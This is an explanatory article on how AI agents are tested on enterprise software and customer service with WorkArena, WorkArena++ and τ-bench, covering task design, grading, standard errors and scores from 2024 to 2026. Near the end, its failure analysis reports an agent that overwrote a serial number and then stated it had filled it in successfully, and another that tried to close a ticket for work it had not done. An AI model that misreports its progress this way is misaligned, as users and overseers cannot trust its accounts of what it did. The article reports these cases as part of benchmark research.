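# How AI agents are tested on enterprise work with WorkArena, WorkArena++ and τ-bench

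## What the three benchmarks ask an agent to do

WorkArena, WorkArena++ and τ-bench are benchmarks for AI agents, all released in 2024. Each is a fixed set of tasks whose results are checked automatically, so researchers can compare agents. In WorkArena (March) and WorkArena++ (July), an agent uses a web browser to do office jobs in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to run their internal services. The agent might filter a list of incidents, order a laptop or set up an account for a new employee. In τ-bench (June; tau stands for tool, agent and user), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes orders or bookings, and must follow the company's written rules. Agents scored low on all three benchmarks in 2024.

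### An agent and its surroundings

A language model takes in text, or text and images, and produces only text. An agent, in this field, is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a goal and a description of the current situation, writes one action, receives the result, and writes the next action.

Suppose a manager wants a laptop for a new hire and asks an agent to order it through the company's web portal. The model receives the request and the page's accessibility tree, a text description that lists each element's role (link, button, text box), wording and identifying number. The model responds with an instruction to click element 42, the link to the hardware catalog. Ordinary software carries out the click in a real browser and sends back a description of the page that opens. The model picks the laptop, fills in the quantity, presses the order button and reports that it has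 finished. This takes five or six turns of the loop if nothing goes wrong. If the model clicked the wrong link, it has to detect the mistake from the next page and go back.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark for web agents, defines the loop formally. At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the goal, the current observation $o_t$, and all its earlier actions and observations. The action changes the software's state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The difference between state and observation matters for grading because the state includes the database behind the page, and the agent sees only what the page shows of it. If an agent reports that a customer has a flight, it should be graded on whether the reservation exists in the database, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

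An agent's environment is the software and data it acts on during a test, such as a copy of ServiceNow or an invented retailer's order records. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that cancels an order. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt and tools, controls how much of the history the model receives, passes the model's actions to the environment, and ends the run at some limit. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, limits each task to 30 agent actions. A score therefore belongs to the model and harness together, as Anthropic insists, and "the score of model X" is shorthand for its score in a particular harness.

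### Screens and functions

The laptop agent worked through a graphical interface, using the same links, buttons and forms as a person would. In τ-bench, the agent instead calls functions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. One function in τ-bench's shop exchanges items in a delivered order. It takes the order number, the items to send back, the replacement items, and the payment method for any difference in price. If the order is still on its way, the function changes nothing and returns an error message.

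The two routes are difficult in different ways. On a web page, the agent can identify the right action and still fail to carry it out, because the field it needs is behind a closed tab or the menu opens only on a right-click. When the agent calls functions instead of using a screen, it has to choose the right function, fill in the right values and, in τ-bench, work out whether the company's rules allow the action. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well on the other.

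Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, argue for having agents use graphical interfaces because many programs have no suitable API, and because a person can watch an agent work on the screen and take over at any moment, which is harder when the agent works through API calls. Companies seem to want agents that can use both APIs and graphical interfaces. Sierra, the firm behind τ-bench, bought the start-up Anon in November 2026. Its co-founder Mason (2026), in *Sierra acquires Anon*, describes technology that lets agents sign in to websites and fill out forms where no API exists.

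### What earlier tests left out

Tests of agents on web pages go back at least to 2017, when *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues) introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. MiniWoB, the collection of small tasks that came out of this work, is still used in an extended version. Its toy pages have tasks such as clicking the button with the correct text and forwarding a message from a mock inbox that needs no scrolling (Farama Foundation documentation, *Environments List*). An agent that fails at these tasks will fail in an office too, but passing them is little evidence that it can complete a form with 26 fields, some of which appear only after the user fills in others.

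WebArena was much more realistic than earlier benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked out the main kinds of site, and built working versions of four: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software development and a system for managing a web shop's content. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia. A typical task is to find the ergonomic chair with the best rating. WebArena grades the result of the agent's work, for instance by checking whether the shop has recorded an order. Many older tests compared the agent's clicks with a reference sequence, which penalized agents that reached the goal another way. The WebArena paper reports 812 tasks made from 241 templates, although the papers on WorkArena and WorkArena++ describe it as having 190. WebArena does not include the enterprise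 software that office workers use every day.

Another line of tests measured whether a model, given a request and a list of functions, would produce the right function call. Yao and colleagues object that in all the tool-use tests they surveyed, the user speaks only once, at the start, and supplies everything the agent needs. Real customers often leave out details. A caller who wants "to return the bottle" may have two orders with bottles in them and may not know that the shop accepts only one return per order, so the agent has to work out what to ask and then ask it.

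### ServiceNow and Sierra

ServiceNow is an American software company, founded in 2003. Companies use its cloud platform to manage routine internal work, such as IT requests, personnel matters, customer service and security incidents. When an employee's laptop breaks, they fill in a form, which creates a ticket for someone who can deal with the problem. Drouin and colleagues cite over 7,000 corporate customers in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest US firms by revenue. A University of Iowa profile (2025) gives a figure of over 8,400.

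Researchers at ServiceNow, working with several Montreal universities and the AI institute Mila, built WorkArena because nobody had tested web agents on enterprise software. They say such software is often designed for function over ease of use, so employees take a long time to learn it and then spend much of the day on repetitive steps. Agents could take over some of that work and could help people with impaired vision, for whom complicated screens are inaccessible. ServiceNow was also a practical choice because it gives developers free copies of its platform with demonstration data, so outside researchers can run the test on the real product.

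Each of the first WorkArena tasks was a single operation with every value specified, such as sorting a list by given columns or creating a record with given entries. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), written by much of the same team, calls those tasks "extremely simplistic and trivial for humans", though agents at the time often failed them. Real jobs combine such operations. To bring a new employee on board, someone has to create an account, order a computer and register it in that person's name, carrying details from one page to the next. WorkArena++ contains 341 workflows of this kind and presents each in two ways. At level L2, the agent receives the steps in a message. At L3, it finds a ticket with the details of the case and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base, a searchable store of internal articles. The original single operations became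 L1.

Sierra, founded by Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, sells AI agents that answer customers on behalf of other companies. For example, the US insurer Guardian Life will have Sierra's agents take about a million calls a year on dental benefits, and also handle payments and claim checks, according to Dina (2026) in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*. In November 2026, Sierra was raising money at a valuation of $30 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*.

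The launch post, *τ-Bench*, explains why Sierra built the test. An agent that serves a company's customers has to gather information over many exchanges with them and with the company's systems, follow the company's rules even when a customer would prefer otherwise, and behave the same way across millions of conversations. An average score does not reveal that consistency, since an agent that averages 50% might solve half the tasks every time or every task half the time. Sierra's researchers therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task.

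ServiceNow and Sierra both have a commercial interest in the benchmarks they made. ServiceNow's researchers used the company's own product to test office work, and Sierra designed a test for a kind of agent it sells. Both companies published their code and tasks, so outsiders can inspect the tests and have found faults in them.

### The tests compared

| | WorkArena | WorkArena++ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
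| Interface | Web browser | Web browser | Function calls, plus messages to the customer |
| Who gives the task | A user, in one explicit chat message | A user, in a chat message with the steps (L2); a ticket, with the procedure in the knowledge base (L3) | A simulated customer, in the course of a conversation |
| Number of tasks | 33 | 682 (341 workflows in two forms) | 115 retail, 50 airline |
| How success is checked | Code inspects the database, the page or the agent's answer | The same, for whole workflows | Code compares the final database with the correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's messages |
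| What is repeated | Each task, with new details each time | A sample of tasks, with new details if researchers draw further samples | The identical task, with a conversation that varies |

WorkArena launched with 29 tasks, and the final version adds four that involve reading dashboards. Each task is a template that a program can use to generate many instances, each with a different laptop to order or a different list to sort, for example.

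The numbers in the last row of the table mean different things for WorkArena and τ-bench. When a researcher runs a WorkArena task ten times, the ten instances differ, so mixed results may come from instances that vary in difficulty or from an inconsistent agent. In τ-bench, the customer's hidden instructions and the starting database stay the same across runs, and only the wording of the two language models changes. Mixed results there point to differences in the conversation, which either the agent or the simulated customer can cause.

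### Success rate and standard error

On all three benchmarks, each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, with no partial credit. An agent that completes four of a workflow's five steps scores the same as one that completes none. The success rate is the average of these scores, usually given as a percentage.

Any such average depends partly on luck, and the standard error expresses how much. It is the typical distance by which the success rate would move if researchers repeated the whole exercise with fresh runs. For $n$ independent runs and a success rate $p$, the simplest estimate is

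$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent that succeeds half the time, one pass through τ-bench's 50 airline tasks gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and one pass through the 115 retail tasks gives a little under 5. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 50% after one pass through the airline tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%. A lead of three or four points after one pass is very weak evidence that one agent is better. Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials per task for their main results, which reduces the part of the error that comes from chance in the conversations.

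For WorkArena, Drouin and colleagues ran each agent on every task with ten seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an instance), for a total of 330 runs per agent. They estimated the standard error with a stratified bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing results, group by group, and averages each sample. They drew 1,000 samples, and the standard error is the spread of their averages. The groups seem to be the tasks, in which case the mix of tasks is the same in every sample and only the results drawn for each task vary.

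The standard error depends on how it is calculated. For the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Drouin and colleagues give a standard error of 1.5 points. Boisvert and colleagues reprint the result with an error of 2.7 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 330 runs. The smaller figure is reasonable for someone who cares only about these 33 tasks. Neither figure includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. An agent that cannot operate the filter menu will fail the filter tasks under every seed, so running each task with ten seeds gives much less information than testing ten times as many different tasks. For a company that wants to know how the agent would do on its own office work, the uncertainty is larger than either figure.

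## WorkArena: single operations in enterprise software

One of WorkArena's 33 tasks is to create an incident, the record ServiceNow keeps of something that has stopped working. The agent receives a message that lists each field to fill in and the exact value to enter. It does not have to diagnose the fault or decide who should deal with it, so the task tests only whether the agent can enter the right values in the form.

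### One form, from start to finish

A framework called BrowserGym runs each task, which is a short program with four functions. The first, `setup()`, logs in to ServiceNow, creates any records the task depends on, opens the starting page and returns the goal, which appears in a chat window as a message from the user.

The agent then fills in the form. Some fields are ordinary text boxes. Others show suggestions as the agent types, and the agent has to select the right one. Some forms have a pop-up calendar for dates or put some of their fields behind tabs. If the agent sets the incident's status to "Resolved", the form then requires an entry under "Resolution notes".

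After every action, BrowserGym runs `validate()` to check whether the agent has completed the task. For a form, this function looks in the database for the record the agent created and compares its values with the expected ones, so an agent gets no credit for a form it filled in perfectly but never submitted. The function returns a reward, a flag that shows whether the task is over and sometimes a chat message about an error, such as an empty mandatory field. When the run ends, `teardown()` removes whatever the run left behind.

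The fourth function, `cheat()`, is the oracle, a hand-written script that completes the task in the same browser. It shows that the task is possible. If an oracle stops working after ServiceNow changes its pages, the maintainers know which task to repair. Oracles can also produce correct examples for training, and *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used them this way to train small models.

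### What the agent sees and what it can do

ServiceNow's researchers released WorkArena together with BrowserGym, which connects an agent to a real browser. BrowserGym also runs WebArena and MiniWoB, so researchers can test the same agent on all three benchmarks. At each step, it gives the agent the chat, the list of open tabs, and the current page in three forms: its underlying structure (which the harness can convert to HTML), its accessibility tree, and a screenshot. Each page element comes with an identifier, its screen position, and labels showing whether it is visible and clickable.

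BrowserGym also shows the agent any error message from its last action. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to click a search button while a list of suggestions covers it. The click fails and the page does not change, but the agent learns why from the error message in its next observation and can close the list before trying again.

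An agent acts by writing short commands. `click("42")` clicks the element with identifier 42, and `fill("42", "Printer offline")` enters text in it. Other commands choose from a menu, press keys, hover, drag, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address or send the user a message. Researchers can also let the agent click at screen coordinates or write arbitrary Python code. Python is more powerful, but using it means running untrusted code. In the main 2024 experiments, agents referred to elements only by identifier and took one action per step.

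BrowserGym shows only the current page, so any record of earlier pages, actions or reasoning has to come from the harness.

### The task families

The 33 tasks fall into six families, and the table splits the list family into filtering and sorting. The fourth column gives the average number of browser actions the oracles needed, from the easiest task in each row to the hardest.

| Family | Tasks | Instances | Oracle actions | What the validator checks |
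|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists: filtering | 6 | 6,000 | 13–20 | The list on the page meets the conditions |
| Lists: sorting | 6 | 900 | 7–8 | The list on the page is in the right order |
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | 10–47 | The new database record has the right values |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | 4 | The agent's answer is on a list of accepted answers |
| Service catalog | 9 | 3,550 | 4–9 | The order in the database has the right items, quantities and options |
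| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | 1–2 | The agent's answer contains the right numbers and labels |
| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | 3–7 | The agent has reached the right page, or is logged in as the right user |

The 19,912 instances include many variations on the same task. Drouin and colleagues capped the number at 1,000 per task because lists and forms allow far more combinations than anyone could use. Two instances of the incident form task use the same form, but differ in what the agent types and, to some extent, in which fields it has to find.

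The knowledge-base task took the most work to construct. The researchers wrote 100 facts, such as the password to a conference room, and had GPT-4 write an article around each one. GPT-4 also produced ten wordings of a question about each fact, and the researchers kept a question only if GPT-3.5 could answer it from the article. GPT-4 then listed other acceptable forms of the answer, so that an agent that replies "85%" is marked correct when the article gives "8.5/10".

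A standard evaluation uses ten instances of each task, so families with more tasks count more toward the overall score. The catalog accounts for 90 of the 330 runs, filtering for 60 and the knowledge base for 10. An agent that failed every filtering task and passed all the others would score 81.8%.

### Why the pages are hard

The HTML of a ServiceNow page is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long, even after researchers remove scripts and styling. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Among the models in the 2024 study, Llama 3 could process 8,000 tokens at once, GPT-3.5 could process 16,000, and GPT-4o could process 128,000, which was still too few for the largest pages. The researchers therefore gave the agents accessibility trees on WorkArena, which are much shorter but omit much of the layout.

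ServiceNow's pages also have an unusual structure. They nest other pages inside them (iframes) and keep some components in separate compartments (shadow DOMs) that a simple search of the page's code does not reach. They also use ServiceNow's own HTML tags, so what a model has learned from ordinary websites helps less. BrowserGym handles the nesting, but the agent still has to work out what an unfamiliar control does.

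The pages also change while the agent is using them. Fields can appear, disappear or become mandatory, so an agent that plans all its actions from its first view of the page will sometimes plan for fields that are no longer there.

### The 2024 results

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, completed 42.7% of the tasks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 completed 17.9%, and GPT-3.5 completed 6.1%. The same GPT-4o agent scored 66.1% on MiniWoB's toy pages and 23.5% on WebArena.

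GPT-4o's success rate varied widely between task families. It completed 77.8% of the catalog orders, 40% of the forms and 10% of the sorting tasks. None of the models completed any filtering tasks.

To filter a list, the agent clicks a small icon to open the filter panel, adds one to five conditions by choosing a field, an operator and a value for each, and presses "Run". For example, it might be asked to find all incidents with a certain priority that belong to a certain person. Drouin and colleagues describe this as fairly simple for a human and attribute the agents' difficulty to the non-standard control. The results fit that explanation, since the agents did much better with catalog pages, which also required selecting several options but had more familiar buttons and menus.

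### Reasoning, memory and screenshots

Drouin and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one feature of the agents at a time and testing them again. They used a different seed for these runs, so the starting scores differ slightly from the main results.

Llama 3's score fell from 20.0% to 8.5% without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action. Removing the list of earlier actions also lowered the score from 20.0% to 8.5%. GPT-3.5 fell from 8.5% to 6.1% without chain-of-thought. That drop could be chance, since each score has a standard error of more than a point, but GPT-3.5's drop on MiniWoB was much clearer. The researchers write that chain-of-thought was crucial for all three models, but their published ablation for GPT-4o has no run without it.

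Letting agents reread their earlier reasoning sometimes made them worse. GPT-3.5 dropped from 8.5% to 3.0%. GPT-4o went from 45.5% to 42.4%, a difference that the standard errors could explain, and Llama 3 did about as well either way. According to the researchers, agents with this memory tended to stick to early decisions even when these were wrong. The memory also had little benefit because most of these tasks keep all the information needed on the current page. WorkArena++, by contrast, requires agents to remember details from one page to another.

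More recent models seem to benefit from a different kind of memory. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave agents copies of the pages they had seen in the previous few steps. GPT-5.1 improved from 55.8% to 58.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a small reasoning budget, improved from 28.5% to 39.4%. Agents with this history repeated the action they had just taken less often.

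In 2024, screenshots made little difference to GPT-4o's overall score, which was 41.8% with them and 42.7% without. The effect varied by task family. With screenshots, scores rose from 60% to 90% on menu tasks and from 62.5% to 72.5% on dashboards, but fell from 77.8% to 65.6% on catalog orders. The menu result rests on only 20 runs. The dashboard gain makes sense, since a picture would help an agent read a chart. In 2026, Enomoto and colleagues found that adding screenshots to the accessibility tree raised the scores of stronger models by about one to seven points.

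### Too few steps, or too little of the page?

The 2024 agents had at most 15 steps per task. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks might need more if the agent takes only one action per step, as theirs did. The oracle averages more than 15 actions on five of the six filtering tasks and four of the five forms, which make up nine of the 33 tasks. It takes 47 actions to complete the form for a new hardware asset, so the agents almost certainly could not have finished that task.

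But the oracles do not always take the shortest route, and some instances have fewer fields than others. GPT-4o completed 20 of its 50 form tasks. Only one form has a short oracle, and it accounts for at most ten of those completions, so at least ten were on forms whose oracles average more than 15 actions.

The step limit also doesn't explain the worst results. GPT-4o sorted lists correctly only 10% of the time, though sorting takes the oracles about eight actions. It failed all ten attempts at filtering the list of users, which takes the oracles about 13 actions. More steps would probably have raised the score on forms, but the agents' main problem with lists in 2024 was that they couldn't operate the controls.

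The step limit matters more for later agents, because they get further before they run out of steps. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list 30 steps as the suggested maximum for L1, but a limit of 15 remained in use. *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 steps on a selection of L1 tasks, and GPT-5.4 took between 27 and 34 on average, depending on the help it received. Those averages include failed runs, in which an agent may take many steps without making progress, but a 15-step limit would still have stopped many of the runs early.

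The other confound is that the models did not all receive the same amount of the page. The harness limited prompts to 40,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 15,000 for GPT-3.5 and 8,000 for Llama 3. It shortened longer prompts by removing text from the end of the page, so a button the agent needed could be cut if it was near the bottom. Adding features to the prompt also left less room for the page, so when a new feature lowers the score of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 in an ablation, part of the drop may come from lost page text.

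This probably explains some of the gap between Llama 3 and GPT-4o, but not why GPT-3.5 did worst, since it had almost twice as much room for its prompt as Llama 3. For GPT-4o the cuts may have been rare. In the 2026 tests by Enomoto and colleagues, prompts with an accessibility tree averaged only about 6,700 tokens, although individual pages can be far longer. Later versions of the harness shorten several parts of the prompt in turn, for instance by dropping older steps from the history, instead of only cutting from the end.

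### Scores in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 scored 79.1% on L1 in August 2025, according to jaiswala's *new-results* submission to ServiceNow's public leaderboard. The entry is marked as departing from the evaluation protocol, with a note that the step limit was raised from 15 to 30. The entries for Claude 4 Sonnet (63.3%) and GPT-5-mini (60.6%) have no such note. Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from the extra steps, but nobody has published a run of the same agent with the 15-step limit.

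The best score on the full set of 330 runs has barely changed since. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports 79.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which used the same tasks but different checks, reports 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 as a browser agent and 79.1% when the model worked from a terminal.

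Comparing results by task family shows what lowers the scores. The table compares the original GPT-4o results with those for o4-mini, from Zhuang and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Pro, from Lù and Reddy. Small differences in score mean little because the harnesses differ.

| Family | GPT-4o (2024) | o4-mini (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists: filtering | 0% | 16% | 35% |
| Lists: sorting | 10% | 27% | 88.3% |
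| Forms | 40% | 78% | 72% |
| Knowledge base | 80% | 54% | 100% |
| Service catalog | 77.8% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Dashboards | 62.5% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Menus | 60% | 88.6% | 100% |
| All tasks | 42.7% | 55.8% | 79.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed 67 of its 330 runs, and 39 of those failures were on filtering tasks. It succeeded on about 90% of the other runs. Sorting looked almost as hopeless as filtering in 2024, but it is now close to reliable.

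### Has list filtering been solved?

No published result that reports these tasks separately shows them solved, but the best agents are well past Gemini 3 Pro's 35%. Scores depend heavily on the format in which the agent receives the page. When Enomoto and colleagues replaced the accessibility tree with full HTML, including layout information, and kept the 15-step limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4% to 67.0% overall, and GPT-5.1 from 55.8% to 73.3%.

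Filtering accounts for 11.8 points of Claude's gain, or 39 more filters out of 60, so the agent must have completed at least 65% of them with HTML. Fifteen steps are evidently enough for most filters, and much of the difficulty came from information that the accessibility tree leaves out.

The researchers think HTML probably helps the stronger models by showing which elements lie on top of others. With HTML, these models less often tried to click covered elements. The researchers did not test this explanation by removing the layout information alone, so the cause remains uncertain. HTML can also hurt weaker models. With it, the score of the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and the model more often referred to elements that did not exist.

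Chen and colleagues reported the highest L1 score of 2026, 92.3%, in October. They gave GPT-5.4 a library of written procedures and tips, and eight example runs for each task. Both came from recordings of the oracles running on other instances. Without this help, the model scored 45.6%.

The researchers removed tasks whose oracles were unsuitable or no longer worked, which left 270 test instances, and allowed the agent 100 steps. The result is not comparable with scores on the full set. Bechard and colleagues measured 69.4% for a browser agent with the same model and no library, which suggests that the selected tasks were harder or the basic agent was weaker.

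Chen and colleagues do not report filtering separately, but one tip in the library concerns it. If no value is available for a condition, the agent should run the filter with that value empty instead of guessing. The tip came from a recording in which the oracle left the "assigned to" condition empty, whereas GPT-5.4 would have filled in a person's name. So at least some of the remaining failures may come from not knowing how to handle an empty value, which is easier to teach than operating the panel.

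All these scores come from models available by April 2026, so they may well understate the best agents' ability to use a filter by the end of the year.

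## WorkArena++: workflows that require planning and reasoning

WorkArena++ tests agents on whole jobs, such as removing duplicate entries from a company's expenses. Office workers usually filter a list as one step in a job like this.

### Building workflows out of single operations

Most of the building blocks are L1 tasks, which already have oracles. For example, the oracle for setting up a new employee runs in sequence the scripts that create the account, order the laptop and register it. Where L1 lacked a needed operation, such as changing an existing record, Boisvert and colleagues wrote one.

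The validators combine in one of two ways. In the new-employee workflow, they check the account, the order and the registration one at a time. In some other workflows, a database query checks the whole result. Anyone can lengthen a workflow by appending another operation, such as giving the new employee a first assignment, along with its oracle and validator.

This makes it easy to produce variations, which make up many of the 341 workflows. Three kinds of job account for 192 of the workflows: calculations based on charts (87), choosing investments (57) and scheduling changes to IT systems (48).

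Each run uses a new user account, which the software deletes afterwards, so an agent that hides a column in a list doesn't change the list for the next agent. The pages also use the logo and colors of one of ten invented companies, such as Charlie's Cookies.

### One expense task at two levels

At L2, the agent receives a chat message with three steps for removing duplicate expenses. The steps are to open the "Expense Lines" page in the "Cost" application, filter the list for entries whose description contains a certain hashtag, and delete entries with the same description until only one is left. The message does not include the page's location in the menu or instructions for using the filter panel.

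At L3, the chat message is just "Please complete the following task." The browser shows a ticket with the details of the case, which refers the agent to an article in the company's knowledge base. The article has four rules for choosing which duplicate to keep:

1. If only some of the duplicates are linked to a task, such as an incident, keep those.
2. If all of them are linked, or none are, keep the oldest.
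3. If they have the same date, keep the most expensive.
4. If they also cost the same, keep any one of them.

Suppose two entries for a projector rental are both dated March 12, one for $400 and one for $650, and neither is linked to a task. Under the third rule, the agent should delete the $400 entry. If the $400 entry is linked to an incident, the first rule applies and the agent should delete the $650 entry instead. The agent has to check the links, dates and amounts before it deletes anything. In one L2 version of this task, the instruction in the message is to keep the most expensive entry, so the agent doesn't have to work out which rule applies.

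On an L3 task, the agent also has to go back to the ticket, set its state to "Closed Complete" and press "Update". If it doesn't press the button, it fails the task even if it deleted the right expenses.

L3 does make navigation easier, because an agent that finds the article can follow its link to the list of expenses instead of searching the menus.

### Five groups of skills

Boisvert and colleagues sort the workflows by the main skill they require. Each workflow counts as two tasks, one per level. The fourth column gives the number of instances in the standard test.

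| Group | Workflows | Tasks | Instances per level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | 132 | 44 | Schedule changes to IT systems without overlaps |
| Information retrieval | 39 | 78 | 56 | Find the item lowest in stock on a chart and reorder it |
| Data-driven decisions | 156 | 312 | 55 | Choose the investments with the highest return within a budget |
| Memorization | 28 | 56 | 48 | Set up an account and a laptop for a new employee |
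| Infeasible tasks | 52 | 104 | 32 | Recognize that a form lacks the field the user wants filled in |

In the scheduling tasks, all changes must fit into a given period without overlapping, and those with a higher impact come first. A high-risk change takes three days, a moderate-risk change two and a low-risk change one. Usually, no more than a day may pass between one change and the next. With that limit, if a moderate-risk change starts on Monday morning, it ends on Wednesday morning, and the next change must start by Thursday morning.

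The memorization group is easier than its name suggests. In 32 of its 48 test instances, the agent must go to a certain page and perform one operation there, such as sorting a list or placing an order. At L2, these are little more than L1 tasks with some navigation added. The other 16 involve setting up a new employee or removing a departing one.

In every infeasible instance, the agent has to report that the task is impossible, and in half of them it also has to give the reason, such as the name of the missing field. An agent that immediately declared every L2 task impossible would therefore get 16 of the 235 instances right, or 6.8%, which is a useful baseline for judging single-digit scores.

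For the standard test, the researchers put similar tasks together, since ordering an iPad takes much the same skills as ordering a MacBook, and then drew instances to give the five groups of workflows more even shares. Data-driven decisions fall from 46% of the workflows to 23% of the test, while memorization rises from 8% to 20%, which raises the score of an agent that can do little besides memorize.

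### Choosing investments within a budget

The investment tasks are small cases of the knapsack problem, a standard problem in mathematics. Each investment $i$ has a cost $c_i$ and a return $r_i$, and the agent has a budget $B$. It has to decide whether to take each investment ($x_i = 1$) or leave it ($x_i = 0$):

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B$$

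Suppose the budget is $100,000 and there are four investments (the numbers are invented):

| Investment | Cost | Return | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $90,000 | 1.50 |
| B | $50,000 | $72,000 | 1.44 |
| C | $50,000 | $70,000 | 1.40 |
| D | $30,000 | $33,000 | 1.10 |

The best choice is B and C, which use up the whole budget and return $142,000. Choosing by return per dollar would start with A, which leaves $40,000, enough only for D. Together, A and D return $123,000.

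Four investments give only 16 combinations to compare, but each additional investment doubles the number. The agents in the 2024 study could click, type and send messages but could not run code, so the model had to do this comparison in its written reasoning.

The agent first has to find each investment's cost in the "Amount" field and its return in the text description. Depending on the task, it then reports the total return, lists the chosen investments, does both, or deletes the investments it rejected. Even at L2, where the message lists the steps, the agent has to find the best combination itself.

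### The 2024 results

Boisvert and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral on 235 instances at each level. Agents had at most 50 steps, which was enough for the oracles to finish most of the sampled tasks. Because so many workflows require agents to remember earlier pages, the harness gave each agent a record of its previous actions and reasoning.

GPT-4o completed seven L2 task instances (3.0%), all in the memorization group. With screenshots it completed nine, and the two additional ones were retrieval tasks. The other models completed none. At L3, every model scored zero, although zero successes in 235 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.3%.

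These scores may reflect failures on single operations rather than bad planning. GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the single operations in L1. If each operation in a workflow had the same independent chance of success, it would complete about 8% of workflows with three operations and 1.4% of those with five. It also failed every filtering task in L1, so it would probably have got stuck on the expense task before it had to compare any expenses.

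### How well people did

To check whether the tasks were reasonable, the researchers asked 15 volunteers to try them at ServiceNow's Montreal office. The volunteers watched a 15-minute video about the software and the test, explored the software for another 15 minutes, and then worked on up to seven tasks each. They attempted 98 instances, 49 at each level, and succeeded on 93.9%.

GPT-4o also ran on these 98 instances. The paper's text gives the model's overall success rate as 2.1%, but the results table gives 2.1% for L2 and 0% for L3. The L2 figure corresponds to one success, so the rate across both levels was about 1%.

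The 15 volunteers were members of ServiceNow's research team and students from local institutions, not typical office workers. Eleven had worked for ServiceNow, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that many of them had jobs that did not involve using the product. Seven volunteers said they had never used it, and 13 used it at most a few times a month. The group was also unusually well educated, though the tasks don't need specialist knowledge.

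The volunteers had some advantages over the agents. They had no limit on the number of actions, and a panel on the screen showed whether the task was complete, so anyone who thought they had finished too early could keep looking for what was missing. At L3, most volunteers at first changed the state of the ticket but forgot to save it. The organizers then told everyone to press "Update", and nobody made the mistake again. Without the announcement, the volunteers' L3 score would probably have been lower.

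None of this explains the gap in 2024, since GPT-4o never got far enough in an L3 task for the announcement to have helped. But the 93.9% is a rough figure. The standard error at each level is 3.4 points, which leaves out the uncertainty from testing only 15 people. The results for individual skill groups are even less precise, because some are based on eight instances, where one failure lowers the score by 12.5 points. The study shows that people can do these tasks after brief training, but the 93.9% is too imprecise to use as the score an agent needs to match office workers in general.

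The volunteers succeeded equally often at L2 and L3, with three failures at each level. Reading a ticket and looking up a procedure apparently didn't make the tasks much harder for them, at least once they knew how to save the ticket.

### How the agents failed

Boisvert and colleagues read through the runs of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and describe several kinds of failure.

Some agents missed or failed to act on information they had. One agent wanted to open the "Hardware" link, whose identifier was a252, but tried to click 252. The click failed without the letter, which marks elements inside a nested page. Another agent had to sort a list by number. It noted in its reasoning that the list was already in the right order, but clicked the column header again.

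One agent failed to explore the form it was filling in. It had completed all but one field of a change request, and the last field was behind a tab called "Closure Information". The agent never opened the tab. It typed the text into a different field, replacing what was there, and submitted the form.

**Invented buttons and commands.** Agents sometimes used commands that BrowserGym had not given them, such as `check` and `uncheck`. The researchers suspect that the models learned them from examples of Playwright, the browser-control software underneath BrowserGym. They also classify one agent's attempt to click `button:has-text("All")` as an imaginary button. But that is valid Playwright notation for a button, so the agent may have had a real button in mind and used the wrong notation for BrowserGym.

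An agent's actions can contradict its written reasoning. In one task, an agent had to order five purple iPad minis. It had opened the page for an iPad mini case, and wrote that it still needed to go to the hardware store and order the iPads. It then ordered the case, which ended the run.

Agents sometimes reported or assumed progress that had not been made. While registering a computer, one agent could not find the cost center field, so it typed "IT" over the serial number it had just entered. It then opened the correct tab and wrote that it had filled in the serial number successfully. In an L3 task, an agent read the description of the work in its ticket, mistook it for a record of completed work, and tried to close the ticket.

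One agent clicked a search box to search for "Hardware". The click produced no error and no visible change, and the agent kept clicking the same box until it ran out of steps.

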